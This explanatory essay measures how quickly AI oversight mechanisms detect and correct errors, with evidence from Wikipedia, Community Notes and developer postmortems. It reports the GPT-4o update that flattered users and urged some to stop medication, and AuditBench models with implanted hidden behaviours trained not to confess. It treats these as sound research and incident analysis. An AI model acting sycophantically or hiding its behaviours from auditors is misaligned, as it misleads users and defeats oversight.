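# How fast AI oversight mechanisms correct errors, and why some errors persist

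## Measuring how soon an error is found and reversed

AI oversight includes finding and reversing errors in AI systems that people have begun to test or use. For example, a chatbot may give a false answer about a medicine, a safeguard may let a dangerous request through, or an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) may submit a form it should have left alone. An oversight mechanism is any standing arrangement for finding and reversing such errors, including errors in what people publish about AI systems. Mechanisms differ in cost, in who runs them and in how much of a system they cover, but all of them can be judged by how soon after an error begins someone reverses it and how often no one ever does.

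Five mechanisms matter most for how soon an error is found and reversed. User reports are complaints and corrections that people who use a system send to its operator or make in public. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid fault they report, and a red-team bounty pays anyone who can make an AI model behave in ways its safeguards should prevent. An independent monitor is a person or program outside the team being monitored that continuously reviews an AI system's activity. An audit is an examination at a set time, against stated criteria, by someone not responsible for what is being examined. Incident databases collect records of harms and failures involving AI, and some also include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. These databases help people recognise the same failure sooner the next time, but do not reverse errors themselves.

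Laws and standards usually make the organisations that build or deploy an AI system mainly responsible for monitoring it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is not enough, because the signs of an incident are often scattered among cloud providers, partner companies, downstream developers and users, so no single organisation has all of them.

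### The life of an error

An error can pass through five stages: it starts, someone detects it, the people it affects are notified, someone repairs it, and someone checks that the repair has held. The detection delay runs from the start until a person able to act on the error knows of it. It therefore continues if a customer notices the error but doesn't report it, or if the customer's report sits unread in a queue. The repair delay runs from the end of the detection delay until the error is reversed. The time to correction is the sum of the two delays.

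It is hard to say when an error starts. Suppose a developer releases a flawed model on 1 March, the flaw produces its first wrong answer on 1 June, and a user reports it the next day. The detection delay is 93 days if counted from the release, or one day if counted from the first wrong answer. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved problems in the field when an AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. If two companies follow different conventions, their published delays may not be comparable.

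The time taken to notify the people affected is a separate measure, because a company can know of an error, and even fix its own system, without those people knowing. When an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, the company discovered it 72 days later and told the police nine days after that, according to the dates in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

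*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists the repairs available to a developer that controls access to its model: barring particular users, limiting how often anyone can call the model, filtering its output or switching off features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. Several of these contain an error without removing its cause, so it helps to time containment and removal of the cause separately. *AIR* (2026) does this for an automated system that handles incidents caused by AI agents. The paper measures how long the system takes to establish that an incident has occurred, to contain the damage and recover, and then to write a new rule against a repeat. The rule-writing time varied more from task to task because some incidents needed more complicated rules.

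Some errors cannot be repaired even after they are detected. O'Brien and colleagues leave out models whose files anyone can download, because a developer can do little to enforce restrictions on copies it does not hold. The repair delay for an error in such a copy may never end.

The final check is the easiest stage to skip. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), makes it a separate stage. It recommends that developers verify and strengthen containment before they let an AI agent resume work. Measurements of correction time should also take this check into account, so that if a company patches a fault on Monday and the fault returns on Thursday, Monday is not recorded as the date of correction.

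### Speed, coverage and false corrections

A mechanism's speed is how quickly it reverses the errors it does reverse, and its coverage is the share of all errors it would ever find. A mechanism can do well on one and poorly on the other. Published figures tend to emphasise speed, because a median time to correction normally leaves out errors that nobody corrected. An operator could truthfully report a median of two hours even if half of all errors went uncorrected for years.

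Software engineers have distinguished the two quantities for decades. *Facing the Facts* (2008), a paper on errors in spreadsheets, separates the percentage of defects that a review process detects from the number it detects per unit of time or effort. It also notes that nobody knows the true number of defects in a product. The number detected per week requires only a count of the defects found, but the percentage also depends on how many were missed.

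AI incident statistics have the same gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. This is good evidence that the monitors missed many incidents, but it doesn't show what share of all incidents either humans or monitors caught, because the total includes only those that a person or a monitor noticed. A record with no entries is even weaker evidence. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) treats such a record as an absence of evidence that reflects limited detection and reporting, not as proof that no harm occurred.

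A mechanism that reversed everything at once would score perfectly on both speed and coverage, so a fair comparison must also count false corrections, meaning reversals of something that was right. False corrections matter most where errors are rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, a mechanism that reverses 90% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones fixes 90 errors but introduces 198, raising the number of wrong answers from 100 to 208. To reduce the number of wrong answers at that error rate, it would have to reverse fewer than about one in 110 right answers.

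A false correction is also a new error, with its own start date and detection delay. It may be harder to reverse than an ordinary error because it looks like the result of a check. The usual defence is triage, sorting incoming reports by whether they are real and how urgent they are, but this takes time. Sidhu and colleagues observe that when there are many alerts, human operators must keep validating them, and that this work grows as monitoring expands. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want designers of alert systems to limit both missed errors and false alarms, though reducing one usually increases the other.

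### A simple model

Suppose a mechanism can find a share v of all errors, and reverses those at a constant rate r, so that every findable error still standing has the same chance of reversal in the next hour. By time t the mechanism has reversed a share

v(1 − e^(−rt))

of all errors, where e is the constant 2.718. The curve climbs, bends and levels off at v. Coverage sets the height of that ceiling, and r sets how soon the curve gets close to it. The half-life, the time it takes to reverse half of the errors within reach, equals 0.693 divided by r.

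The expected number of faults found in software testing follows the same curve in the Goel–Okumoto model, which *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) describes as the classic of its kind. Engineers fit the model to the history of failures so far and extrapolate to a total.

Now compare two invented mechanisms over 90 days. Mechanism A can find half of all errors, with a half-life of two hours. Mechanism B can find 90%, with a half-life of 60 days. An error that nobody reverses counts as lasting the full 90 days, and over a window of T days the average life of an error works out at

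(1 − v)T + v(1 − e^(−rT))/r.

Under A, half of the errors last about three hours on average and the other half last 90 days, for an overall average of 45 days. Under B, one error in ten lasts the full 90 days and the rest average 56 days, for an overall average of 59 days. A has the lower average, but B has reversed more errors by day 90 (58%, compared with 50% under A). A reached 50% on the first day and stayed there, and B caught up around day 70.

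Running both mechanisms helps a great deal if their blind spots are independent, meaning that B is equally likely to be able to find an error whether or not A can. B then works through the half of the errors that A can't find, and the average life of an error falls to about 30 days. If the blind spots overlap as much as possible, A can't find any of the errors that B can't. The table shows the results.

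| | Reversed by day 30 | Reversed by day 90 | Ever reversed | Average life, 90-day window | Average life, one-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 45 days | 183 days |
| B alone | 26% | 58% | 90% | 59 days | 113 days |
| Both, independent blind spots | 63% | 79% | 95% | 30 days | 57 days |
| Both, coinciding blind spots | 62% | 76% | 90% | 31 days | 71 days |

Over 90 days, the overlap raises the average life of an error only from 30 days to 31. But it doubles the share of errors that are never reversed, from 5% to 10%, and over a year the gap in average life grows to two weeks. When each mechanism is used alone, errors have a shorter average life under A in any window up to about five and a half months, and under B in any longer one, so a one-month trial will favor faster mechanisms.

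Overlapping blind spots do far more harm when both mechanisms have low coverage. For example, adding a second mechanism with the same speed and 50% coverage as A would cut an error's average life over 90 days from 45 days to about 23 if their blind spots were independent. If both missed the same half of errors, the average would stay at 45 days.

The model makes three simplifications that affect how to interpret real data. It combines detection and repair into one rate, so a low r could mean that people were slow to notice errors or slow to fix them. It also treats all findable errors as equally easy to find. In practice, people find the conspicuous ones first and the rate falls as the harder ones remain, so someone who fits the curve to the early weeks may mistake errors that are slow to surface for unfindable ones. Finally, it gives every error the same weight, although one error in a popular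 feature can do more harm than fifty in a rarely used menu. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* objects to defect counts for this reason. It argues that users care about the chance of running into a fault, and that calculating this chance from a count requires knowing how people actually use the software, which is notoriously hard to estimate.

### Estimating the errors that remain

One way to measure v when nobody knows how many errors exist is to plant some on purpose. A planted error has a known place and start time, which makes it possible to time its correction accurately and to know when it was missed. Researchers have timed the removal of false claims they planted in Wikipedia. The US air-defence system SAGE used planted signals to keep radar operators alert, and programmers later borrowed the idea.

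*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) credits Mills, in 1972, with turning the practice of planting errors into a way to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose a tester plants 20 errors in a program, and reviewers who do not know where they are find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. The reviewers found three quarters of the planted errors. If they also found three quarters of the real ones, the program had about 40 real errors, and about 10 are left.

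With only 20 planted errors, chance can skew the estimate considerably. Finding 15 of them gives a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91% for the true detection rate, which would put the real total between 33 and 59. Planting more errors narrows that range.

The calculation assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as real ones, and planting more errors doesn't help if they differ in kind from the real ones. If the reviewers catch 75% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones, the 30 real errors they found imply a total of 60, so 30 remain instead of the estimated 10. The 2010 spreadsheet paper reports that roughly this happened in software engineering, where the method succeeded in estimating the remaining easy errors but failed on the difficult ones. People plant the kinds of errors they can think of, which depend on their preconceptions. An error's position also affects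 how visible it is.

In AI research, too, an auditor's score on planted errors depends partly on how they were planted. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviours to compare auditing methods. The implanting method made a large difference. An automated investigator had more success with models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents than with models that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made the audit harder still. Nobody yet knows which training method, if any, produces behaviours that best resemble the faults that arise by accident in ordinary training.

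The model must also reliably show the planted error. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered control model did (the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference had to exceed 20 percentage points). Seven passed. An auditor who caught exactly those seven would score 54% on a count of all 13, even though the six supposed misses were behaviours that the models did not reliably show.

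A second method doesn't require planting errors. Ecologists estimate an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate the total number of errors from two separate searches. The estimate is the number of errors found in one search times the number found in the other, divided by the number found in both. If users report 24 errors, an audit finds 20, and 12 appear in both, the estimate is 40. The two searches found 32 different errors, so about 8 remain unfound.

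Shared blind spots also bias this estimate, making the number of remaining errors look too small. If users and auditors both tend to find conspicuous errors, their lists will overlap more than they would by chance. With 16 shared entries, the formula gives a total of 30, so only 2 errors appear to remain. More elaborate versions allow for errors that differ in difficulty and searchers who differ in skill. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies them to crowdtesting, in which many outside testers try out a piece of software. In its worked example, six batches of reports contain 12 different bugs, seven of which appear only once, and the estimated total is 24. Having so many bugs that appear only once suggests that many others have not yet been found.

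False alarms push the estimate the other way. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the algebra for the case where one list is complete and correct. The true number is then multiplied by the ratio of all entries on the other list to its correct entries. If 20 of 30 entries are correct, the estimate is 50% too high. According to the same paper, the early validation was thin. When Eick and colleagues introduced the method to software inspection, they applied it to 13 review sessions for which nobody knew the true number of defects.

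### The competing views

Much of the disagreement over AI oversight comes from different guesses about v and r. Supporters of open crowds expect a high r, because among enough readers somebody will notice a mistake within hours and can often fix it immediately. Those who put users first argue similarly that people who rely on an AI model encounter its failures before any specialist does. Supporters of bounties argue that ordinary users never trigger some faults, and that money will bring skilled people to look for them. Advocates of continuous monitoring point out that a program can review every action a system takes, at any hour, without waiting for a complaint.

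Audits and incident records appeal more to people who worry about coverage. An auditor with access and a list of criteria can check things that users have no reason to examine, although critics question how hard an auditor will look when the audited company is paying. Defenders of incident databases argue that without a shared record, each organisation will have to discover the same failure for itself.

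Some disputes apply to all five mechanisms. One is about whether people correct errors for money, for recognition, because the error hurts them, or only once the law protects them from retaliation. Another is about which step takes the most time. Many proposals would add more searchers, on the assumption that detection is the slow step. Other people argue that faults have become easy to find and that reports now arrive faster than anyone can repair the faults, in which case more searchers would mostly lengthen the queue.

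## The case for open crowds: false claims planted in Wikipedia and notes on social media

Supporters of open crowds hold that errors are corrected fastest where anyone can see and undo them, because every reader is a possible corrector. Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that almost anyone can edit, comes closest to this arrangement. It also stores past versions of its articles with the time of each change, so researchers can tell to the minute how long a falsehood lasted. Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), is more restricted. Volunteers write corrections to misleading posts, but readers see a correction only after other volunteers have approved it.

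Wikipedia and social media notes correct what people and programs publish, but they cannot change an AI model, so their results apply only partly to AI systems.

### Falsehoods planted in Wikipedia

Alexander Halavais ran an early test around 2004, while teaching at the State University of New York at Buffalo. Posing as a visiting law lecturer from Oxford, he added 13 errors to Wikipedia articles. He wrote, for example, that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years and that a Disney film had won an Oscar for film editing. He expected some of the errors to last, but volunteers removed all 13 within three hours. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* described the result as a good sign for group-run projects.

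The result is weaker than it looks because Halavais planted all 13 errors under one invented identity. Wikipedia lists each account's edits on a single page, so an editor who caught one false claim could have used that list to find the rest. If that happened, all 13 corrections followed from a single detection.

The philosopher P.D. Magnus tried to reduce this effect by making his insertions harder to trace. In November and December 2007 he added short, unsourced false claims to articles about philosophers. His *Fibs in the Wikipedia* gives the raw data for 36 of them. Editors reversed 15, marked three as needing a citation, and left 18 alone. Anderson's *48 Hours on Wikipedia* summarizes this as a third to a half corrected within 48 hours. The median response took 2 hours 15 minutes, and roughly twice as long in less prominent articles. Fourteen of the 15 reversals came in the first eight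 hours. These numbers are close to those of Mechanism A in the earlier example, which had a half-life of two hours and a ceiling of 50%, although a two-day test is too short to show the real ceiling.

Even with Magnus's precautions, editors who caught one falsehood often found others. An editor who described his work as mostly "vandal patrol" removed the claims about Hempel, Montaigne and Aquinas about 44 minutes after they appeared, and a different editor removed three more after about five hours. One editor also removed two claims about John Stuart Mill and one about Kierkegaard. Magnus had added the second Mill claim to test how diligent that editor was. Excluding the six removals that followed a first find in these three groups lowers the score from 15 out of 36 to 9 out of 30. Luck also played a part. A claim that David Hume had wrestled with sportsmen in Bristol stood for 52 hours,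 until a vandal pasted sexual nonsense into the same article. The editor who removed the vandalism asked for a citation for the wrestling claim two minutes later.

Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and got "surprisingly similar results", although the site and its community had changed.

Gregory Kohs left his errors in place for longer, with a much worse outcome. *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist* (Durusau, 2015) reproduces his account, which says that he put false information into 30 articles and that in 63% of cases it lasted for weeks or months. Three of the falsehoods had been up for more than six weeks and had reached over 125,000 readers. One of them was that rhyolite, a volcanic rock, causes the pain of inflammation. Kohs then began removing the errors himself, but after he had fixed eight articles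 an administrator blocked his account. Another editor began restoring the falsehoods, on the theory that a blocked user's edits should be reversed on sight.

That editor was judging edits by who had made them. The same shortcut may have removed all of Halavais's errors at once, but in Kohs's case it produced false corrections.

The tests are small, and each man chose which false claims to plant, so the percentages shouldn't be read as rates for Wikipedia as a whole. They are still compatible with one another, because editors can remove a third of new false claims in an afternoon and leave many of the others up for months. Even a false claim that is removed quickly can do harm. Columbia Journalism Review describes a fake quotation that newspapers copied even though editors removed it three times, once within six minutes.

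### Hoax articles that lasted

A much larger body of evidence comes from hoaxes that other people planted. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec studied 21,218 articles about invented people, things and events, all of which editors eventually flagged and deleted. Since November 2007, trusted volunteers have patrolled new articles, reaching 80% of them within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of that check, but the share rose only to 92% after a day, 94% after a week and 96% after a month. One hoax in a hundred lasted more than a year.

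The longer a hoax had survived, the better its odds of surviving further, so these figures are a poor fit for a simple model in which every findable error has the same chance of reversal in the next hour. If editors had kept catching 90% of the remaining hoaxes every hour, none of the 21,218 would have survived the first day, but 8% did. A hoax that survived its first day had an even chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. Deletion seldom caused the delay, since editors deleted 88% of the hoaxes within a day of flagging them.

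The sample contains only hoaxes that someone caught, so it can't show what share of all hoaxes Wikipedia catches. But when Kumar and colleagues searched the site's revision history with a program trained to recognise hoaxes, they found some that nobody had discovered.

Their data also count against the simplest form of the argument that more readers means faster correction. If every reader had the same small chance of spotting a hoax, readers would catch hoaxes after a roughly constant number of views, and popular ones much sooner. Hoaxes with more daily traffic were discovered earlier, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and 24 hoaxes passed 10,000 views. Part of the reason is that readers are poor at recognizing hoaxes. When people had to choose between a hoax and a genuine article without looking anything up, they identified the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and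 86% for the program. They tended to trust anything formatted like a proper Wikipedia article. Editors seem to rely on appearance too, because the genuine articles they had wrongly flagged looked even less like typical entries than the hoaxes did.

### Where the speed comes from

Wikipedia's fast corrections seem to come less from its millions of readers than from a smaller number of volunteers with good tools. One public page lists edits across the whole site live, and another lists new articles awaiting a check. Editors can also keep a watchlist, which shows recent changes to articles they choose. Programs score incoming edits and reverse the ones that look like vandalism, usually before a person has seen them. Wikipedia keeps the old version of an edited article, and an editor with the right tool can restore it in one click, so undoing damage normally takes less effort than doing it. When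 Magnus planted the claim that paintings by Michel Foucault had been discovered after his death and sold at auction, an editor reversed the edit in three minutes and sent a ready-made warning to the IP address it came from.

Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, measured how much one of these tools contributes. ClueBot NG, among the busiest anti-vandalism programs on the English Wikipedia, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. While it was down, people took almost twice as long to reverse bad edits. They reversed a smaller share of the edits made during the outages, but later editors eventually reversed the bad ones they had missed. In the model's terms, losing the bot nearly halved r and changed v little. The outages were not a randomised experiment, but vandals had no obvious reason to change their habits on those days. The finding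 should apply fairly well to any mechanism that puts a fast automatic filter in front of slower human reviewers, provided that the reviewers can find what the filter would have caught.

Nearly all these tools direct attention to recent changes. This would explain why the chance of discovery falls so steeply after the first hour: once an edit drops off the list of recent changes, most of the people looking for errors no longer see it. It also suggests that the crowd will be slow to notice errors that arise without an edit. For example, when a journal retracts a paper, a Wikipedia citation to it becomes misleading even though the page hasn't changed. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports that the median correction time for such citations was nearly four years. The physical sciences had the shortest median, at 228 days.

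AI models lack most of this machinery. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who can't see what the same model told anyone else and can't restore an earlier version of the model. Its developer may be able to search the logs, but the public has no list of recent changes to watch. Wikipedia's record is therefore a better guide to AI errors that appear in public, such as machine-written text on an open website, than to errors in private conversations. When his repeat study appeared, Magnus compared the two in a blog post, *It took me years to write it* (2023). He recalled Jim Hendler's remark that Wikipedia had earned some of its acceptance by changing its culture and practices, and added that ChatGPT has no such culture or practices to change.

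### How a Community Note reaches readers

On Wikipedia, one person can publish a correction alone, and another can undo it. X publishes a correction only after people who usually disagree with each other agree on it.

The process starts when a contributor writes a short note on a post that seems misleading, normally with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The software then looks for approval that the raters' general outlook doesn't explain. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe the method, a form of matrix factorisation. In simplified notation, it treats the rating that a person gives a note as roughly

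m + g + h + p × s

where m is the average of all ratings, g is how generous this rater tends to be, p is the rater's position, s is the slant of the note, and h is the note's own helpfulness. Nobody tells the software anyone's politics. It estimates p from patterns in past ratings, and on X the result lines up closely with the left and the right. A note appears under the post if h passes a threshold.

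Suppose 100 left-leaning raters (p = −1) and 10 right-leaning raters (p = +1) judge two notes. A partisan note gets approval from 90 left-leaning raters and one right-leaning rater, or 83% overall. A plain note gets approval from 70 left-leaning raters and seven right-leaning raters, or 70% overall. A majority vote would favour the partisan note. If we ignore m and g, the software matches the partisan note's approval rates of 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right with h = 0.5 and s = −0.4. The plain note's rate is 0.7 on both sides, which gives h = 0.7 and s = 0. With a threshold of 0.6 for h, only the plain note would appear.

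The method also pulls h towards zero when ratings are scarce, so three favourable ratings are not enough to publish a note. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Until raters reach a verdict, its status is "Needs More Ratings". R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that some notes with this status have had too few ratings, while others have had dozens, most of them favourable, but nearly all from one side. The software holds back this second group until people on the other side agree.

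A note can also lose its approval as more ratings come in. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 437,396 notes written up to July 2024, of which 10.0% appeared under their posts. Of those, 30.2% later disappeared, so about 7% of all the notes stayed up. Some of these removals were presumably right, but removing a sound note left readers with an uncorrected error again.

### How often and how soon notes appear

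The share of notes that appear has stayed low. R Street Institute counted 423,915 notes in data from September 2025 to March 2026, and raters approved just under 10% of them. The proportion had been drifting down since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). The share is even lower in smaller language communities. The Institute for Democracy and Civil Society (2025) found that 6% of 35,508 German notes appeared.

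These percentages are shares of the notes that people wrote, so they don't measure coverage in the sense used so far. Many misleading posts never get a note, but some posts get several and need only one, and some notes deserve to fail.

A note has to be written and then rated, and both steps take hours. For health topics, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours from a misleading post to its first note, and another 7.2 hours for raters to reach a verdict. Across all topics, the median wait for a verdict is about six hours. R Street Institute found that three quarters of the notes that got a verdict had it within about 15 hours, while the slowest tenth took 45 hours or more. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, puts the median time from a post to a visible note at over 15 hours, and at 19 hours in German.

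Fortune (2025) reported a much longer delay than these, from a study by the research group DDIA in which notes took an average of 14 days to appear in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) also calculated an average, which a few very slow notes can pull well above the median, but got only 21.7 hours from the writing of a note to its approval. The two studies probably differ in which notes they included or when they started timing. *Timeliness* also found that notes written late are less likely to be approved, and that those that are approved take longer.

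Notes work quite well once they are visible. Miller and colleagues cite an estimate by Slaughter and colleagues that reposts fall by 46% after a note appears. They also cite Chuai and colleagues, who found that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly double the odds that users delete them. But most views and reactions come in the first hours, so late notes have less effect. If a post already has 80% of its eventual reposts when the note appears, a 46% cut in the rest lowers the total by only about 9%.

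In incident handling, this is called containment. The false post stays up with a warning attached, and if an image generator made its picture, the generator is unchanged.

### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began to accept notes from AI programs run by outside developers. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) describes the plan, in which both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. A new AI writer has to pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes before raters see its work. After that its daily allowance depends on its score, which X calculates by subtracting rejected notes from approved ones and dividing by the total. A writer may submit 50 notes a day with a score of 10% and 500 with a score of 20%.

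The number of notes reaching readers each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes and so are describing their own product. Their program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that appeared. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time. Some posts become available to such programs within nine minutes of publication, but the median delay is about three hours even on the broadest feed.

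People and AI programs also tended to cover different posts. Of the posts that ended up with an approved note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. This fits the hope that the two mechanisms have different blind spots, although some volunteers may have held back because a good AI note was already there.

Li and Bakker tested the quality of AI notes more rigorously. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their program submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters on the left, centre and right all rated the AI notes higher on average. The gap was about ten percentage points among centrists and smaller towards the extremes, especially on the right. Yet only 13% of the AI notes appeared, against 18% of the human ones. The AI notes had usually arrived later, because X offered a post to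 AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, and late notes collect fewer ratings (a median of 22 against 51). When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher.

R Street Institute found the opposite pattern in display rates, with 18.0% of AI notes shown compared with 8.9% of human notes. That comparison covers every note on the platform, including human notes on posts that hardly anyone saw, so it is weaker evidence of quality than Li and Bakker's.

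The weakness of AI notes is that many correct posts that need no correction. When raters marked an AI note as unhelpful, their most common reason, given in 50.6% of cases, was that the post did not need a note. R Street Institute describes one note that correctly traced the origin of a meme character, though the post was only a joke. Such notes are a mild form of false correction. Raters keep most of them off the site, but R Street Institute estimates that this took volunteers 6,900 hours over seven months.

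That time is now the scarce resource. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submissions grew by 59% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Together, these figures imply that total ratings rose by only about 3%. Better-aimed notes can still win more approvals for the same effort. R Street Institute calculates that a successful AI note takes 304 ratings, compared with 908 for a human one. But AI writers have not shortened the wait for a verdict, which is about six hours for both AI and human notes.

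Note writing has become concentrated. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found that X runs the six that dominate. If one company's program drafts half of the corrections, the kinds of error it tends to overlook will go without a note more often, however many people are available to rate notes.

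### Obscure and disputed errors

Critics of open crowds accept that they quickly fix obvious mistakes in popular places, but say they are slow to act, or never act, when an error is obscure or people disagree about whether it is an error. The Wikipedia evidence supports the point about obscurity. Corrections took twice as long in Magnus's less prominent articles, and the citations to retracted papers that remained for years were often on specialised pages.

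Community Notes has more trouble with disputed matters, because its approval rule keeps notes from appearing when raters disagree. DiResta gives an example from the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election. Influencers claimed that officials were rigging the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt, citing screenshots of the Associated Press website taken while it was updating. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and fact-checkers wrote about it. Both people and AI programs submitted notes, but none appeared. Before the US midterm elections that November, the ratings company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false election claims it examined on X had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Emergencies are also difficult for the system. During the hurricanes of 2024,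 ISD found notes on only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims, and they took an average of 46 hours to appear.

Defenders reply that some notes must go unpublished if the published ones are to be accurate and believed. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues in which 97% of the notes examined, on COVID-19 and vaccines, were entirely accurate. A rule that let one side publish notes alone would produce more corrections but also more false ones. DiResta, though frustrated, still thinks a correction from a crowd can persuade people who distrust professional fact-checkers. Some evidence indicates that a note's wording matters as well as the dispute itself. R Street Institute found that 15.8% of AI notes on political topics appeared, compared with 5.7% of human notes, which suggests that neutral language can win approval from raters who would have rejected an angrier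 version. The notes on the Los Angeles count still failed, and AI writers have a further problem with fresh rumours because they have nothing to cite until somebody has investigated and published the facts. Even after that, DiResta found, many state and local government websites block automated visitors.

The case for open crowds on obscure errors is that the alternative is often no check at all. One researcher told Retraction Watch that "Wikipedia eventually gets it right", but conceded that nearly four years was a substantial delay. For prominent claims, the alternative is professional fact-checking, and Miller and colleagues cite work by Zhao and Naaman that found crowds were faster. The same work found that on common subjects of misinformation, the crowd tends to build on what professionals have already published, which accounts for part of its speed.

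Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States, introduced its own version of Community Notes, and had its first nationwide election under the new system in November 2026. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) concluded that volunteers had put notes on politicians' posts but that some of these notes were not fact checks. Outsiders cannot easily establish how quickly the notes appeared, or how many never did, because, as Indicator observed, Meta copied X's system without its data transparency.

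## The case for user reports: the people using an AI model notice first

Supporters of user reports expect users to find an AI model's faults before anyone else does, mainly because there are so many users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in April 2025. Suppose a fault spoils one answer in 10,000. A developer who tries 1,000 test prompts before release has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If users then ask a million questions a day, the fault will spoil about 100 answers on the first day. Users who get a bad answer can only report it and wait for the developer to act, whereas a Wikipedia reader who spots an error can remove it.

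Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) add in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that users know their own jobs and backgrounds, so they run into problems that no developer thought to test for.

Some developers have published the start and end dates of faults that users complained about, which makes it possible to measure how long the corrections took. These cases are a skewed sample, because companies rarely publish such accounts of faults that their own tests caught before release. Like the record of deleted Wikipedia hoaxes, they also include only errors that someone caught, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all errors gets caught.

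### The GPT-4o flattery update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and agreed with almost anything. According to Dai and colleagues, it encouraged users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it supported delusions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. The model did well in automated tests of its behaviour, but none of them measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the trial users and went ahead.

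By Sunday, after two days of watching usage and feedback, staff could see something was wrong. That night they contained the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. In all, staff took about three days to detect the problem and about two to repair it.

The expert testers had sensed a problem before release, so users weren't quite the first to notice. But the testers had only an impression to set against favourable numbers. Users posted many public examples, and Dai and colleagues argue that OpenAI noticed because so many people were posting about the same thing.

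User feedback had also helped cause the fault. The update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings are a poor way to detect flattery. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

### Six faults in Claude

Anthropic has published two similar accounts. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers bugs in the systems that run its Claude models, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers three changes to its programming agent, Claude Code.

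| Fault | What users got | Began | Reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Worse answers from servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, broken code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Word-selection bug | Answers in which the likeliest next word had sometimes been dropped | 25 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 10 and 18 |
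| Lower default effort | Less reasoning before each answer | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Lost reasoning | An agent that forgot why it had made earlier choices | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limit | Terser messages and slightly worse code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

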